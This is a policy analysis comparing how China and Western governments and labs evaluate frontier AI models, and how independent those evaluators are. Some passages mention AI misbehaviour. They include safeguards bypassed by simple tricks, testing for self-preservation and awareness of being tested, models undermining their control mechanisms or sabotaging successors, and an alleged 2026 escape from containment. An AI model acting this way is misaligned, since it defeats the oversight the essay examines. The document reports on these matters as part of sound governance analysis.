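Chinese legal scholars have noticed that CAICT and the Shanghai laboratory lack the power to hold back a dangerous model. Zhou Hui of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences argued in late 2025 that a future law should let the State Council, China's cabinet, suspend the development or deployment of AI that poses an extreme risk. Liao Huijiao and Zhang Taolüe of Tongji University pointed out that China lacks adequate ways to assess the risks of open-source models, and proposed a permanent centre to do so. Neither proposal would make much sense if either institute already had this power.

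The clearest recent case of a delay over frontier risks came from a company, Z.ai. In August 2026, it announced that it would withhold the weights of its new model, GLM-5.3, for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Z.ai had trained it to do this by letting it practise in controlled environments. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 per cent on CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*. It scored below both on a test of developing working attacks. Z.ai gave selected security partners early access while it tested and strengthened the safeguards.

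Axios did not mention any order from a regulator or any role for an outside Chinese tester. Z.ai assessed the danger itself, chose how to respond and set the length of the two-week delay. By comparison, a company that wants to launch a chatbot in China can spend months satisfying officials about its answers. The delay gave defenders some time to repair their systems, but Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people modified or used the model once the weights were public.

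The state may be gaining another way to hold models back. In July 2026, Reuters and the Financial Times reported that the authorities were considering tighter export controls on advanced AI, after meeting companies about restricting foreign access to the most capable models, including unreleased ones. The authorities had introduced new controls by late October. AI Safety in China said these did not mean the end of open weights.

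## Who evaluates in China and in the West, and how independent they are

No single Chinese institute has the job of testing frontier models. Concordia AI, which surveyed the field in *China's AI Safety Evaluations Ecosystem* (2024), had more than 40 Chinese safety evaluations in its database by the end of that year. At least three government-backed research institutions had published tests covering frontier risks. But the central government had not created a national AI safety institute like those Britain and the United States set up in late 2023.

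Two city governments had set up similar bodies. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #17*, Shanghai opened a safety and governance laboratory in July 2024, a partnership between Shanghai AI Laboratory's governance centre and a local body that tests and certifies information security. Concordia had seen no news of the laboratory's activity by early 2025. Beijing followed in September 2024 with an institute under Zeng Yi, an AI ethics specialist at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The institute's deputy director, Wei Kai, also ran CAICT's AI research institute and has since become a vice-chair of TC260's AI safety group. The bodies are formally separate, but some of the same people run them.

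Foreign institutes therefore had to work out which Chinese bodies they could partner with. *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, a 2024 study by the American think tank IAPS, searched open sources for government-linked Chinese bodies that, like the US and UK institutes, worked on technical research and evaluation, standards, and international cooperation. CAICT was among the most promising. Because the study covered only government-linked bodies, it can't show how much Chinese testing happens outside the state.

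In February 2025, leading Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) at the AI Action Summit in Paris and presented it as China's counterpart to the foreign institutes, as Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* reported. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) described a consortium that could let China take part in international discussions, after the international network of institutes had started without it. However, the Carnegie Endowment found that the association was not set up to test models. AI Frontiers reported that many observers had expected a domestic testing body after the Party called for an AI safety supervision system in 2024. CnAISDA instead gives a formal platform to experts with strong government and foreign connections, such as the former vice foreign minister Fu Ying and the computer scientist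 Andrew Yao. A foreign government that talks to CnAISDA reaches influential people, but they neither run the tests nor decide on filings.

Chinese safety research has grown quickly since then. *Nathan Goes to China*, the Cognitive Revolution podcast's account of a visit, used Concordia's database to report that China was producing 50 to 60 safety papers a month by mid-2026, which it called more than ten times the 2023 rate. Concordia itself counted about seven papers a month in 2023, so the rise is probably closer to eightfold. But a paper on a risk does not test a particular product, and no rule requires developers to act on it. Zhang Linghan, a Chinese legal scholar, has said that China's oversight of frontier AI relies on researchers' own conduct and reporting.

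### Governments that test in the West

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the British government, has evaluated frontier systems since November 2023, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. In April 2024 it tested publicly available models for help with cyberattacks, chemical and biological knowledge, autonomy and the strength of their safeguards, and found that even basic tricks could get past the safeguards. AISI's *Fourth progress report* reports these results and confirms that the institute had also tested a frontier model before its release.

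Early access to a model depends on an agreement with its developer. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) records one case in which the UK institute received an early snapshot of a model on 22 September 2025 and looked for signs of misalignment, such as self-preservation and awareness of being tested. The outside evaluators could publish independently, but only after the developer had reviewed and possibly redacted the text.

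In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department body, tests models by agreement with their developers. An executive order in June 2026 asked companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*). The order gave the government no authority to approve or block a launch (Tech Times, 2026, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*). In August the White House settled the framework for these voluntary tests, which cover hacking ability (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). It had still not published the framework in September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*), so American officials, like the CAC, test against criteria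 that the public cannot read.

In the West, the European Union has gone furthest towards making evaluation compulsory. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Act has let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models, demand access to them and restrict their sale in the EU. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But a provider does not need the Commission's approval before launch, so the power is more like a product recall than China's filing.

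### Evaluators inside the companies

Private evaluators in the West used to test models mostly from outside the companies that developed them, often when a model was nearly finished. In the second half of 2026, two American developers began giving some of these evaluators inside access.

In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company was giving "employee-like access" to staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests the most advanced models. Anthropic had signed a White House accord in which developers pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto their conclusions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez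 Anthropic* (2026), but it can require redactions.

This kind of access let METR learn more than anyone could by questioning a finished chatbot. From August to October, METR staff held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. In METR's first results, they estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

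The public saw much less of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to report that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, but they can't check METR's account of what it showed.

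METR could also disagree publicly with its host, Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The CAC has never published a comparable disagreement with a developer, since it lists only the services that pass.

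OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a plan to place six people at OpenAI for four months to study whether models try to undermine the mechanisms that control them. Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, planned a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and cheating on tasks.

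Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the pilot's terms in unusual detail. Transluce staff can read the models' raw reasoning and study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally. OpenAI must approve the staff, decides on any request for further access, and can ask for redactions. Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models, but the OpenAI Foundation board's safety committee will receive the full report. Transluce takes no payment and may tell the public which requests OpenAI refused.

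Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) judged the pilot much more restrictive, and Transluce wrote that its own access was not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of assessors and noted that nobody had forced OpenAI to invite them, but concluded that the pilot fell short of the promise.

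| Who tests | Who chooses the tester | Access | Main risks | Who can block a release | Who may publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAC | The state | Working model and the developer's documents | Content security | The CAC | The CAC, which lists only successful filings |
| CAICT | Companies that register, or CAICT itself for open models | Submitted or public models | False facts, unsafe code, agents | No known power | CAICT, usually without company names |
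| UK AI Security Institute | Government and developer, by agreement | Some unreleased models | Cyber, chemical, biological, autonomy | The developer | The institute, sometimes after company review |
| US government | Government and developer, by agreement | Up to 30 days before release | Hacking | The developer | Unclear |
| European Commission | The Commission | Whatever it can demand under the AI Act | Severe risks and breaches of the Act | The Commission, within the EU | The Commission, within confidentiality rules |
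| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | Employee-like | AI that speeds up AI research, among others | Anthropic | METR, after redactions |
| Four assessors at OpenAI | OpenAI | Agreed models and internal tests | Deception, weak safeguards and monitoring | OpenAI | The assessors, after redactions |

### Independent of whom?

An evaluator is independent of the developer if it can choose what to test, get the access it needs and publish a bad result without needing the developer's permission or losing money. It is independent of the state if it can do these things without needing the government's permission. An evaluator can easily be independent of one but not the other.

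The CAC is fairly independent of developers. It doesn't need their consent, because a company that refuses the test cannot lawfully open its chatbot. Still, its officials begin with a report that the company wrote, using a standard that AI companies helped to draft. The CAC has no independence from the state, and this affects how it uses its powers. *Local detours on a narrow path*, an essay on how AI treaties might fail, quotes Concordia's 2025 report on Chinese AI safety, which called enforcement by the CAC and the science ministry "selective and uneven" because it follows political campaigns.

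CAICT answers to the industry ministry, so it is not independent of the state either. It is also close to the companies it tests. In September 2024 it published a report on model safety jointly with Alibaba Cloud, and ten months later it rated the risks of code written by nine of Alibaba's Qwen models. There is no sign that the relationship softened the ratings, but CAICT seldom names the companies behind its scores, which makes it hard for outsiders to check.

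The UK institute doesn't rely on developers' fees for income, but it needs their goodwill to get early access to models. If it criticised a company too sharply, the company might take longer to share its next snapshot. It is also a government body, and ministers can change its priorities.

METR is independent of the state, and its finances help keep it independent of developers. It took no payment from Anthropic, and it reported in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. Anthropic's own criteria require that an evaluator not depend on the company financially or operationally. METR clearly meets the financial requirement, but it is harder to argue that it meets the operational one, because Anthropic provides the office, equipment, computing and data, and decides what to redact.

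A Chinese equivalent of METR would also face political limits. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) argued that the Party's political goals seriously constrain individual Chinese companies and scientists. Concordia is not a state body and publishes results for named models, so private evaluation is possible in China. It is less clear whether a private group could publish strong criticism of the CAC's own tests. The China Media Project also called Concordia "well-connected" and warned readers to judge Chinese promises by observable results.

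### Is Chinese testing state-led and Western testing private?

Chinese developers run most of the filing tests themselves, and some hire commercial safety firms to help. In the West, the British government has tested frontier models for three years, American agencies now have a voluntary window to examine models before release, and the European Commission can legally demand access to them.

In China a public authority can keep a chatbot off the market, while in Britain and the United States the developer normally makes the final decision. The Chinese authority has this power only over services covered by the filing requirement. Z.ai made its own decision to delay releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 because of the model's hacking ability, much as an American company would have done.

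The Chinese state has compulsory power over content, but its arrangements for frontier risks are mostly voluntary. Western governments test for frontier risks, but outside the EU they have little power to act on what they find.

### Power to block against technical depth

Supporters of the Chinese approach can point out that a compulsory test reaches companies that would never volunteer. In the voluntary pilot at OpenAI, a public promise of employee-level access became a set of limited projects two months later, on terms that needed the company's agreement. A company under commercial pressure could also end such access. A Chinese developer that wants to open a public chatbot can't limit or end the CAC's testing in this way.

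The CAC uses its power mainly to police content and hardly at all against frontier risks. That is a decisive objection to the filing process as it stands, but a weaker one to the legal design.

The CAC could add questions about pathogens fairly quickly, since no regulation fixes the content of its tests. Finding people qualified to judge the answers would be harder, and most Chinese institutions with that experience have no say over a filing. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* found a similar gap in Beijing and Washington, and warned that US-China talks on AI would produce little without agencies that can evaluate models, set thresholds and authorise action.

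The Western approach seems technically deeper than China's. METR's staff could compare a company's public account with its internal data, and Transluce's can read a model's raw reasoning. Publication also helps, because other researchers can check a method or dispute a conclusion. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, stressed that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access, EconoTimes reported.

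All of this depends on the developer's consent, and the redactions at Anthropic illustrate the drawback. Anthropic argues that publishing some information would help malicious actors or competitors, so trusted evaluators should see it and share reasoned conclusions. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that this is enough. An auditor can check a company's accounts in private because accounting has settled rules, but there is no settled method for measuring whether a model would try to undermine human control. Two competent evaluators could therefore read the same evidence differently. If Cotra is right, the public needs to see more of the evidence, even when the evaluator is honest. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) similarly criticizes relying on "institutional faith" instead of verifiable evidence.

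Timing is a problem for both approaches. In the Hugging Face incident of 2026, an OpenAI model allegedly escaped containment inside a private research environment. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) noted that this happened before the voluntary American review window would have opened. China's filing would not have covered the incident either, because it excludes internal use.

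Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) concludes that outsiders must work inside a company throughout development. A misaligned model might sabotage its successor long before any release, and the danger depends partly on how well the company monitors its own systems, which a test of the final model can't reveal. Apollo offers this kind of evaluation, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but the incident supports it. Even under the new arrangements, Transluce may examine a model that OpenAI keeps for internal use, but it can report alarming findings to the board's safety committee and not to the public.
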